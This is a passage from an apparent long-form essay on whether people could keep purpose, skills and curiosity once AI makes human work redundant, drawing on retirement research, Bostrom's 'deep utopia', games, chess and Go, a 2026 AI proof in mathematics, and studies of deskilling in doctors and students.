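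This is the best evidence that people can lose paid work and gain purpose, but the increase came mainly from poorer people leaving jobs they disliked. Someone who has stacked shelves for thirty years may now have time for her allotment and her grandchildren. A surgeon who loved operating has more to lose, and the pension rules may not have affected her decision to retire. *Purpose in Life in Older Adults*, a review of this research, reports that the benefit appeared especially in the early years of retirement.

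AI might not start by taking the jobs people dislike. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares 417 occupations using two sets of estimates of their exposure to automation. On the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be the ones people found least satisfying and meaningful. On the 2023 estimates, which take account of language models, that pattern weakens or even reverses. Teachers, therapists and senior executives are now among those whose tasks AI could take over. In full shallow redundancy, the order would no longer matter because every job would go, including those people would have done unpaid.

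### Living where nobody has a job

All the people in these studies lived in societies that still ran on work. This could bias the results in either direction.

Unemployment would probably hurt less if it were universal, because nobody could be looked down on for not working. At present a man without a job has to answer "What do you do?", and his neighbours may suspect him of laziness. Much of what the Rohingya men gained from work may also have depended on the expectation that men should work. Researchers who measure the harm of joblessness today may therefore be measuring a stigma that would disappear if nobody worked.

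Today's jobless and retired people benefit from everyone else's work. A retired electrician's friends still think of him as an electrician, and he learned the skills he uses to rewire his daughter's kitchen over forty years of paid work. Jobs have also shaped people's schooling, weekends and idea of a holiday. A pensioner who enjoys being free on a Monday morning may do so partly because she remembers having to work on Mondays.

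Marienthal and the refugee camps come closest to communities without work, because most people in them were jobless. Having jobless neighbours was not enough to make people content. But the villagers were poor, the refugees had survived mass violence, and both groups had grown up expecting to work. Nobody has studied a prosperous population whose children never expected to have a job, and Russell's question is largely about those children. Even a six-year trial that Vivalt and colleagues mention, which made monthly payments to new mothers on low incomes in four American cities, covered only a third of a childhood.

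### Calhoun's mice

People often cite an experiment on mice as evidence of what abundance does over generations. In 1968 John Calhoun, an animal behaviour researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a walled pen with unlimited food and water, plenty of nesting material and no predators. At first the population doubled about every 55 days. It peaked at around 2,200, well below the number the pen was built to house. By then mothers were neglecting or attacking their young, and many males had withdrawn from the rest. Calhoun called some of these males "the beautiful ones" because they did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. The mice eventually stopped breeding and the colony died out.

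Calhoun's experiment, often called a "mouse utopia", does not prove that comfort destroys societies, though people who retell it often say it does. Calhoun did not compare his colony with an equally crowded one that had to search for food, so nobody can tell what difference the free food made. The pen was also closed, so young mice that failed to win a territory could not leave, as they can in the wild, and kept fighting. Calhoun blamed the collapse largely on the colony having more young adults than social roles for them to fill. This was also a single colony descended from eight animals, so inbreeding may have contributed.

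The collapse of Calhoun's mouse colony is very weak evidence of how people would respond. Even a perfect experiment on mice would be of little use here, because mice cannot organise new activities or vote to change their living conditions. Hundreds of millions of people have also lived without fear of hunger for several generations, and they have not stopped caring for their young. Calhoun's explanation is more interesting than the popular one, because he blamed a lack of roles for young adults, which one might also worry about in a society without jobs. But he based it on mice, and the studies of people are a better guide.

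### Whether leisure could replace work

Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a leisure culture. As Hammerton describes it, schools and customs would prepare people to live well without jobs by encouraging "rewarding interests and hobbies" and the appreciation of art, sport, nature, food and conversation. The reasoning is roughly that other activities can provide what people now get from work, but people often miss out because their upbringing prepared them for little besides employment. On this view, Marienthal's weavers lost their jobs without ever having been taught to do anything but weave.

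Some evidence suggests that leisure can provide purpose. Lewis and Hill (2020), in *Does Being Active Mean Being Purposeful in Older Adulthood?*, used three waves of a large American survey between 2008 and 2016 and found that older people reported more purpose at times when they were doing more leisure activities. The activities may have given them purpose, or a sense of purpose may have led them to do more. O'Neill and colleagues point to retirees as a model for a society without work, because those whose identity does not depend on a job turn to community, care, learning and nature.

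But free time does not produce a leisure culture by itself. The Marienthal villagers had time and a free library, yet they read less. The Americans who received $1,000 a month spent little or none of their extra time on self-improvement. A supporter of Bostrom could reply that neither group had been educated for leisure, and that the Americans gained only an hour or two a week, which is too little to learn an instrument. Both replies are fair, but they also mean that his proposal remains largely untested.

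Bostrom supports it with historical case studies. The English landed gentry are an obvious case. Charles Darwin never needed a job because he had family money, and he spent eight years studying barnacles. But he is weak evidence that people generally use leisure well, because we remember him and have forgotten the many gentlemen who drank and gambled. The gentry also had servants to work for them and tenants who looked up to them, which a whole population cannot have.

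The economist John Maynard Keynes had a gloomier view of the leisured rich. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", he predicted that growth would solve the problem of scarcity and leave mankind, as O'Neill and colleagues quote him, "deprived of its traditional purpose". He thought the wealthy were already living as everyone else eventually would, and that most of those without duties or ties had failed disastrously to cope with their freedom. To ease the change, he suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

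Keynes's remark about duties and ties fits with Jahoda's point about compelling reasons. The gentlemen who did best out of leisure often had estates to manage or sat as magistrates, and other people noticed if they didn't turn up. A leisure culture might therefore need obligations as well as hobbies. Amateur sport already creates some, because a village cricket team with ten players needs an eleventh, and using a machine instead would spoil the match.

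Darwin's example transfers less well because, like the researcher working on motor neurone disease, he wanted a result, and a superintelligence could presumably finish his work on barnacles much faster. The leisure activities most likely to survive are those people value for their own sake, such as singing or cricket, or for the company. Whether a whole life of such leisure would be enough depends partly on what makes a life good, which surveys of retired people cannot settle.

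### Basic income and guaranteed jobs

People whose work is not needed would still need money for food. The usual proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Russell accepts that it could distribute the wealth that machines create. But on The Diary Of A CEO he called it an "admission of failure", because it implies that people have no economic worth or role.

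He is right that an income would replace only one of the things a job provides. For the refugees, cash alone did much less than work, and the American payments raised well-being for only about a year. Yet "failure" seems too strong for the payment itself. Children have no economic role, and people don't regard feeding them as a failure. Retired people live on pensions and, if Yemiscigil and colleagues are right, many have more purpose than before. A basic income would be a failure if a government paid it and considered the problem solved. A basic income would also leave people dependent on whoever paid it, at a time when they could no longer bargain by threatening to strike.

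O'Neill and colleagues share Russell's worry and warn that a basic income could create a "meaning vacuum". They would rather spend the gains from AI on a job guarantee, under which the state pays for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support, education and restoring damaged land. The experiment in Bangladesh gives this idea some support, as a modest part-time job did people more good than the same money without work. However, the experiment lasted only eight weeks, and no machine was available to do the participants' work of counting neighbours.

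Suppose that, in a world with superintelligence, the state guarantees a man a job teaching children to read, though a machine could teach them better. If he does the teaching, the children learn less so that he can feel useful. If he only appears to teach while the machine does the real work, he is in the same position as a clerk whose reports are shredded. He would still have a reason to get up, colleagues to talk to and something to do all day, which covers much of Jahoda's list of what work provides besides pay.

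A guaranteed job avoids this problem if the person it serves wants a human to do it. Russell expects work that depends on understanding people, such as therapy and coaching, to become more important as machines take over other work. He may be right, and if enough people insist on a human therapist, paid work would never disappear completely. But O'Neill and colleagues list therapists among the professions exposed to AI. A patient who has panic attacks may want whatever stops them soonest, whether or not a human provides it, though a lonely patient may well want a person to talk to.

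## Whether life can have purpose when no human effort is needed

People in a society without jobs would still have to exercise and study for themselves, but in deep redundancy they would not need to do even that. Hammerton gives two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could condition our bodies while we sleep, and AI-directed brain editing could add knowledge and skills, such as a new language, without any study.

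Bostrom calls a world where no human effort is needed post-instrumental, because almost nothing a person did would still be useful as a means to something else. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview, he compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and such tasks give life much of its shape. Without them, he asked, would we become "contented pleasure blobs", or would something else give our lives structure?

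This future could be years or millennia away, according to The Independent, and it may never arrive. Bostrom thinks about it now because extreme conditions, like those in a particle accelerator, can separate things that normally occur together. In ordinary life, it is hard to tell what people value for its own sake from what they value because it is useful. Parts of deep redundancy could also arrive early, and by September 2026 some mathematicians feared that it was reaching them.

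### The argument that purpose would disappear

The worry can be set out in four lines:

1. A person has a purpose only if her effort makes a difference to something she aims at.
2. In deep redundancy, AI could bring about every outcome better than she could.
3. So her effort makes no difference to any outcome.
4. So she has no purpose.

The first line follows from the definition of purpose used so far. Anyone who rejects it must say either that the definition is too narrow or that a life can go well without purpose in this sense. The second line depends on what counts as an outcome. The third does not strictly follow from the second, because a machine that could do something may not do it.

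### Whether a good life has to make a difference

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. A woman who runs a soup kitchen meets this condition while people are hungry, but once machines feed everyone, her work would no longer produce value, even if she were just as kind. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that on Metz's theory, life in a "deep utopia", where no human effort is needed, would lack something crucial to meaning.

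But Bostrom asks why a meaningful life should require producing value. A person can also direct herself towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and utopia would contain more good things to love than our world does. On his own theory of meaning, this can be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom presents one plausible theory that gives the answer he wants, without systematically defending it against its rivals.

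Susan Wolf's view falls between theirs. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. On this view, loving crosswords and doing them all day is not enough to make a life meaningful. But an amateur cellist's years of struggling with Bach's suites could be meaningful, even though they do not improve the suites. Wolf's account leaves more room for meaning in deep redundancy than Metz's does, but it still requires people to do more than admire things.

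Bostrom may be right about meaning and still not have refuted the first line of the argument. A man who spends his days loving a forest that machines look after perfectly may well have a meaningful life, but he would lack purpose, because he has no aim that his effort advances. A civilisation of such people might be admirable, but it would be odd to call it vigorous.

Feeling purposeful may not be enough, though some people will argue that it is. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" with which scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would not know that the novel and the friend were illusions. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

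This example shows that a person can feel purposeful without having a purpose, but it is weaker evidence that we are right to care about the difference. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Their answers were roughly split, which suggests that some of our reluctance to plug in is reluctance to give up the life we know.

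Deep redundancy would make the issue practical. In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that people already describe drug trips and mystical visions as the most meaningful experiences of their lives, and a mature technology could produce such feelings on demand. So nobody would have to feel that life was empty. But the feeling might still be mistaken, as the man in the tank is mistaken about his novel.

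Another possibility is that people should care less about purpose. A *Book review* of *Deep Utopia* on GreaterWrong notes that Bostrom only briefly mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and suggests that this is a stronger argument than his main ones. The reviewer thinks Bostrom is mostly addressing left-wing academics in rich Western countries, whose values are recent adaptations to their conditions. This is a fair reason not to assume that everyone would suffer from a loss of purpose as those academics might. But it doesn't settle Russell's question, because people who had learned not to want a purpose would still lack one.

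In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (Lederman, 2026), the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread at the thought that machines will do all the work. He thinks serving other people's needs is good in itself, so its end would be a real loss. But he denies that the change would be a loss overall, since love, friendship and art could more than make up for it. He also finds something narcissistic in mourning the end of disease because one can no longer be a hero.

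He compares his feelings to the grief of older people in his in-laws' Alpine valley, where the local dialects are dying. One has separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled with seasoning. Nobody there wants to return to a time when meals were uncertain, but they miss what has gone. The comparison is convincing as an account of grief, but it does less to show that the gains would outweigh the loss, because the valley's young people gave up a dialect and still had work, children to raise and places to go. Hammerton makes a similar point about Bostrom, that it is much easier to say other goods *might* compensate than to explain how to weigh them.

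### Outcomes that only a particular person can bring about

AI could not bring about every outcome better than humans can, because some outcomes require a particular person to take part. For example, if a grandmother wants her grandson to visit, she wants to see him in particular, so a machine could not take his place, however good its conversation.

Bostrom makes the same point more abstractly. If someone wants to satisfy a friend's wishes, and the friend wants him to do a certain thing himself, he can succeed only by doing it himself. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom admitted that this example was "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. For example, a tradition may count as continued only if its members perform the rites themselves, rather than leaving them to robots. The host, Spencer Greenberg, added that a couple might be disappointed to learn that the best man had asked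 an AI to write his wedding speech, even if it was very good.

Some promises can be kept only by the person who made them. A man who has promised to sit with his brother during chemotherapy has to be there himself, but if he has promised to repay £50, it hardly matters whether he or his bank's software makes the transfer. Friendship contains many promises of the first kind, most of them unspoken.

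Religious duties are perhaps the clearest case, since a robot cannot fast for somebody on Yom Kippur. Alexander wonders whether they would survive superintelligence. He thinks they would not if people could find out for certain that there was no God, and if people could find out exactly what each act of worship achieved, going to church might feel like doing one's taxes. His first point seems too quick, because many people who are fairly sure there is no God still light candles or say a family blessing, often because their parents did. But people who pray for things such as a child's recovery would have much less to pray for.

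A more serious difficulty is that people may stop wanting one another's company. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an emerging consensus that relationships will be what is left once machines do everything else. If so, much depends on whether people keep choosing human company. Greenberg mentioned a friend who still preferred to bring her problems to him rather than to an AI, but who now preferred the AI to some of her other friends. He could imagine her preferring it to him the following year. A lonely colleague might well replace a dull lunch companion with a chatbot, though a grandmother would be unlikely to replace her grandson with one.

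Bostrom's imagined AI nanny poses a version of this problem for parents. As Arena Magazine summarises it, the nanny is flawed in exactly the ways that are good for a child, so a parent has little excuse for sending it away. Lederman replies that much of caring for someone is meeting small needs. If a father puts a plaster on a grazed knee slightly worse than a robot would, the value of his doing it himself could easily outweigh the difference. This is plausible for grazed knees, but not when a parent's inferior care would do the child lifelong harm.

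People could also create such purposes deliberately. In one scheme that Alexander takes from the book, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber somebody to save. He finds this gimmicky, and surely most people would. One difference from the grandmother's wish is that nobody would need the pledge if the climber already had plenty to live for, while the grandmother would still want her visit. Alexander offers the World Cup as a more natural version, since supporters really want their team to win and did not adopt that wish to give the players something to do.

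All this leaves people with many purposes, but perhaps not enough to fill a life. A grandson who visits every Sunday, for example, would still need other purposes for the rest of the week.

### Whether coming second matters

Amodei doubts that a task loses its meaning once an AI can outperform the person doing it. He observes that hardly anyone today is the world's best at anything, and few people seem troubled by it. He can spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain without caring that someone else is much faster. He expects people will still be able to spend years on very difficult projects, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships anyway.

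Amodei is right about the cycling, but his general argument is weaker because people who aren't the best at their work today are usually still needed. A village doctor is far from the best doctor in the world, but the best doctor is busy in Boston and cannot see her patients. Economists would explain this by comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse at everything can contribute, because those who are better have limited time and should spend it where their lead is greatest. Amodei mentions this himself, but he expects AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that comparative advantage no longer protects human workers. An AI at least as good as the best doctor could then treat patients in every village at once. The fact that people don't mind being outperformed today is therefore poor evidence of how they would feel if they weren't needed.

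An example of Lederman's illustrates the same distinction. He argues that we would not think less of Alexander Fleming's life if we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before him. That seems correct, but the alien didn't cure anybody on Earth. If it had also been supplying antibiotics to people here in 1928, Fleming would have saved nobody. His discovery mattered because patients needed it, even if he wasn't the first to make it.

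Even then, human effort can make a difference when AI could do the job better. If a man bakes his own bread while a machine that bakes better bread stands idle, there is a loaf on the table because he baked it. The loaf is worse than it could have been, and whether that is acceptable depends on who has to eat it. If he eats it himself, he can reasonably accept slightly worse bread in exchange for an enjoyable morning. If he is baking for a shelter, hungry people get worse bread so that he can have a purpose.

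Deep redundancy would therefore leave people free to pursue many of their purposes while making some of them selfish. The ones that survive best are those where nobody else bears the cost, or where the other people involved would rather have the human version. (Communities could also agree to do without AI's help, so that human effort was needed again.)

### Games in utopia

If the best surviving purposes are ones in which doing the thing yourself is part of the aim, games are the obvious model. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His fuller definition, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), has four parts. The player tries to achieve a result that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. She uses only means the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient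 ones, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. She accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

The definition includes activities we don't usually call games. Climbing Everest counts, because a climber who wanted only to be at the top could take a helicopter. The race to the South Pole probably counts too, which is why Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects".

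Suits claimed that in a utopia where nobody had to do anything, the only thing left to do would be to play games. He imagined a man in this utopia who wants to build houses and another who wants to make scientific discoveries, although perfect houses are available on request and computers already hold all the answers. They can carry on if they treat the easy route as against the rules, as a crossword solver does with the answers at the back of the book, but carpentry and science would then be games.

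John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, defends a future of this kind in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He claims that work is bad for most people most of the time, so losing it would be no tragedy. He then argues that games can provide much of what we hope to get from work. Players develop skill, make friends, and show courage or generosity. They can also achieve things, and Danaher draws on Thomas Hurka's argument that achieving something difficult is good in itself, even if the goal is trivial. For example, a golfer who hits a hole in one from 180 yards has achieved something, even though nobody needs the ball to be in the hole.

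Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. As he explained on Clearer Thinking, people would set themselves an arbitrary goal that includes a limit on how they may achieve it, so that asking the AI to do it would not count as success. This satisfies our definition of purpose if the person really cares about the goal, because her effort advances it and no machine can advance it for her. Strictly speaking, then, the argument that deep redundancy would abolish all purpose fails.

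But that is a fairly small victory. The people in Suits's story come to suspect that they are only playing, and most cannot bear a life in which they do nothing useful. His hero fears that utopia would end for this reason. A reader commenting on Lederman's essay wrote more bluntly that it is rather hopeless for most people to find real meaning unless they accomplish something beyond games. Another commenter disagreed. He had been retired for over four years, spent his time on films, video games and books, did not look for meaning and was happy. Two blog comments prove nothing, but they show why the answer may vary a great deal from person to person.

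Wolf's crossword addict is a problem for Danaher too. If a pastime has to be worthy of love as well as difficult, only some games will qualify. Chess, which has fifteen centuries of history and its own literature, has a better claim than a tile-matching phone game.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive in any case. If scientists fully understood weightlifting, he suggests, a computer could predict from your genes and training plan exactly what you would be able to lift in two years. A handful of people with the right genes would compete to follow the perfect plan, and one of them would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Team games would be harder to predict, but a computer could still calculate that one side had a 78.6% chance of winning, with the remaining uncertainty due to things like gusts of wind.

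This is a good objection to sport as entertainment, which depends on not knowing who will win, but a weaker one to sport as a purpose. A forecast that a woman will lift 90 kilos in two years assumes that she trains for those two years, and she still has to do that training. Many recreational runners can already predict their finishing times to within a few minutes, and they still race. Top competitors would lose more, because they compete partly to find out who is best.

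He also worries about fairness. If people could redesign their bodies, or live in robot ones, the winner would be whoever had the best equipment, and it would be hard to define an unfair advantage. Sports authorities already face this problem with drugs and running shoes, and they settle it by drawing a somewhat arbitrary line. Utopians could do the same, though they would need to draw many more lines. Brain editing raises the same problem for games of skill. A chess player who had spent ten years learning openings would have to trust that her opponent had not simply installed them.

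His complaint about the book as a whole is harder to answer. He says he is not sure he could write a story about people in deep utopia whose lives we would recognise from outside as happy and meaningful. He can imagine sports, communities and rituals, but not how they would fit together. Russell makes the same complaint about the experts he has asked.

### Chess and Go since the machines won

We already have some evidence, because machines overtook the best human players of certain games years ago. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twenty years later AlphaZero taught itself chess in nine hours, to a level that no human is ever likely to match.

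Nautilus reports that more people play chess now than ever before, that the website Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and that participation in face-to-face tournaments has grown too. Many of those accounts must be dormant, and many players took up the game because of the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy. Still, these numbers would be very hard to explain if chess engines that no human can beat had made the game pointless for most people. Top players also use these engines to train.

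One commenter on Lederman's essay complained that computers have made the world chess championship less interesting, because so much now depends on technical preparation. He thinks this is why people are taking up a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces. If he is right, players have changed the rules to restore some of the difficulty, much as Suits's utopians would.

Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, reacted very differently. He lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. In remarks that Lederman quotes, Lee said that the defeat "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing", and that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Amodei's observation that people don't mind being second fits the amateurs on Chess.com, most of whom never expected to be the best player in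 their own town, but not Lee, who had devoted his life to being first.

Professionals who kept playing Go got better at it. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to judge each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before in the same position, and these new moves became more likely to be good.

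So a superior machine does not have to make its human rivals lazy or unoriginal. But the study measured the players' moves, not whether they enjoyed their careers as much or found them as worthwhile. Professional Go players also had strong reasons to improve, since they still had human opponents to beat and prize money to win.

None of this comes close to deep redundancy, because chess players still have to learn the game slowly and most of them have useful jobs. A game that is enjoyable as a break from work that other people need might be less satisfying as a person's main activity.

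### Mathematics in September and October 2026

Mathematics is a better test, because mathematicians produce results that other people use. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations that describe how fluids flow can break down, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it together for four days. "I am currently completely overwhelmed with an existential crisis in my field," said Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

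Mathematicians' comments on the result were mostly about what people had learned from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript, though mathematicians believe the proof is correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said that the manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting, but that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Tao wrote that the goal had been reached "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed".

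There was also anger about how it had happened. Human mathematicians were getting close to a solution, and two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, have questioned whether the system plagiarised their work, which OpenAI denies. Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao and Maynard, signed a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI then set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and publish new results, but said the group would not advise on how fast the company should go.

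People disagreed about how capable AI had become. Steven Strogatz of Cornell said that AI systems could easily solve the problems he and his colleagues find interesting, if anyone set them to it. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said he had not yet seen AI make the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete* (Klainerman, 2026), published within a fortnight of the announcement, rejects the gloomier view. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, an October account of the "turbulent summer", dates the shock to mid-May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence.

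On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. If specialists were still struggling after two weeks to get ideas out of one proof, they will not understand these soon.

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", which suggests that mathematicians should do what chess players did and keep playing. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, reject this as an unnecessary retreat. They agree that playing a game well can be an achievement even for the loser, but they deny that mathematics is a game AI has won. They think an answer does not solve a problem until people have a proof they can understand and use, even if a computer has checked every line. They also think mathematicians do much besides solving problems, such as inventing concepts, asking new questions, connecting distant fields and training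 students.

De Toffoli and Duede's description of mathematics seems right, but it gives mathematicians less protection than they might hope. The unreadable manuscript shows only how one AI system wrote in September 2026. A superintelligence could presumably write a clear proof and explain it patiently to anyone who asked. It could also invent the concepts and pose the questions. De Toffoli and Duede reply that there would still be more to mathematics than this. Understanding the proof for oneself would certainly remain, because nobody can do that for another person, short of the brain editing that Bostrom imagines.

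Lederman thinks that such understanding may be good in itself even when a machine reached it first, and he reads another Fields medallist, Akshay Venkatesh, as hoping for a mathematics centred on it. Pursuing it would be a real purpose, because the student's own effort advances it. Yet Lederman finds little comfort in this for himself, because he was trained to produce knowledge and would now only acquire it.

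### Why a pastime may survive where a profession does not

The Victorian mathematician William Shanks calculated π by hand to 707 digits, but made an error at the 528th. He then spent years on a table of reciprocals of prime numbers, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. Lederman notes that by the 1940s a machine could have produced the table in a day. Nobody now makes a living by doing long calculations by hand, but people still hold competitions in mental arithmetic.

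A pastime can continue as long as people want to do it and have the time. A profession also needs somebody to pay, and whoever pays usually wants the result. Buyers of mathematical tables wanted correct numbers and did not care who calculated them, so the work went to machines. Chess professionals fared better because they had always sold a contest between people, and a stronger program cannot replace that for spectators who want to watch two humans under pressure.

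Mechanical watchmaking is an intermediate case. When Seiko introduced the quartz watch in 1969, it kept time far better than any mechanical watch, and the Swiss industry nearly collapsed. According to Nautilus, the industry recovered by making watches more elaborate. Some now contain a mechanism from 1795 that corrected for gravity in pocket watches and today mainly shows off the maker's skill. The profession survived by finding customers who cared how a watch was made, but the number of watchmakers it can support is limited by how many people will pay for craftsmanship they do not need.

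Mathematicians are probably in a weaker position than chess players. Governments and universities pay them to prove theorems, teach and preserve mathematical understanding. Funders who mainly want theorems will get them from machines, but those who want people who understand mathematics may keep paying some, though perhaps far fewer than today. Anyone who loves the subject could study it with a better tutor than has ever existed. Mathematics might flourish as a pastime while disappearing as a career, as may already have happened on a much smaller scale with calculating by hand.

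A career supplies pressure from other people that a pastime may lack. A research mathematician has colleagues who need her lemma by Friday, and this keeps her working through months without progress. An amateur would have to get that pressure from a club or a team, as village cricketers do.

Lederman suspects that his and Lee Sedol's values are out of date, and that a later culture will rightly revise them. He may be right. Some children who took up Go after 2016, when the best player was no longer human, have since become professionals. They are among the first people to choose a life's work knowing that a machine already did it better, so it would be useful to ask them why they chose it.

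## Whether people would stay capable and curious

The children who took up Go after 2016 still had coaches, human opponents and prize money to play for. Russell worries that such reasons to learn would weaken for almost every subject at once. If machines ran everything, children would have little practical need for an education, and he doubts that societies would keep providing a serious one. The enfeeblement he fears is mainly a loss of competence, though people who stopped learning would also struggle to keep much agency.

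### The enfeeblement argument

Russell starts from the fact that people do not inherit knowledge, so each generation has to learn everything from speech to surgery. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. Demographers estimate that a little over 100 billion people have ever been born, so his figure comes to somewhat under ten years each, a plausible rough average given how many died in infancy.

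Russell thinks people make the effort to learn because they must. If a generation of children learned nothing, within a few decades nobody could run a power station or set a broken leg. Societies have therefore built up rewards for learning, from school grades to Nobel Prizes. Russell believes these rewards exist mostly because they are useful, and less because of the Enlightenment's love of knowledge.

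A society with superintelligence would keep functioning even if its children learned nothing, because machines would run the power stations and set broken bones. The rewards for learning would then serve no purpose, and Russell told 80,000 Hours that they might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it".

Russell's illustration is *The Machine Stops*, E. M. Forster's 1909 story about people who live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music and medical care at the press of a button. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people through a kind of video call and gives lectures on the history of music. But hardly anyone in the story does anything that needs doing. The people who look after the Machine each understand only a small part of it, and nobody can mend it when it starts to fail.

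Russell counts the life that people led before the breakdown as a disaster in its own right. On that view, a superintelligence made well enough never to break down could still be dangerous. Forster's characters could seem intellectually curious to an outsider because they are always exchanging ideas, but one of their most admired lecturers warns his audience against first-hand ideas.

The most doubtful step in Russell's argument is that learning depends on being useful. British schools went on teaching Latin for centuries after scholars had stopped needing it to read new work or write to colleagues abroad, which counts against him. But Oxford and Cambridge dropped Latin as a general entry requirement around 1960, and the number of pupils taking it later fell steeply. This supports him, because most families lost interest once Latin no longer helped anyone into university. Esteem for learning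 might therefore last a long time after superintelligence if learning still won people something they wanted, such as status.

Small children also ask questions without being paid to. Russell replies that *scientific* curiosity is not natural, and points to children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak, let alone do physics. Those cases are poor evidence, since the stories are often unreliable and many of the children had suffered terrible neglect, but his argument hardly depends on them. A four-year-old who asks why the sky is blue will not be working through the physics of scattered light at seventeen unless someone has made sure she kept learning mathematics in between.

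### Whether doctors lose skills they already have

Nobody can yet study a generation raised alongside superintelligence, but researchers have begun to measure what much weaker AI does to people's skills. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, partly to spot adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). Four centres introduced software that marks suspicious patches on the screen, and the doctors used it in some examinations but not others.

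The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

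AI may not be the reason fewer growths were found in the later patients. The examinations were not randomly assigned, and those patients may have had fewer growths.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after they lost it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the first. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The researchers had expected the improvement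 to last, but found no lasting benefit or harm.

Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working alone. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose software fails for a month, but less so for people living with a superintelligence, who would be more like the Polish doctors, with help always available and little practice working without it.

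The Norwegian trial was also fairly small, and three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Its margins of error are consistent with a moderate loss of skill, though probably not with one as large as the apparent loss in the Polish study. Every doctor in both studies had learned the job before the software arrived, whereas Russell's argument is mostly about people who never learn it.

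### Whether learners acquire skills in the first place

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In maths practice sessions, some pupils used a plain chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, some used a tutor version of it, and the rest had only their books and notes. Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books and notes, but 17% lower in an exam taken without it.

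The tutor version gave hints that teachers had helped to write and avoided giving away the answers. It raised practice scores by 127%, but these pupils did only about as well in the exam as the pupils without AI. The tutor therefore removed most of the harm but did not leave pupils better at maths than their books did.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among adults. The study comes from Anthropic, which sells AI assistants to programmers. Fifty-two people who wrote code in Python at least once a week had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python tool none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

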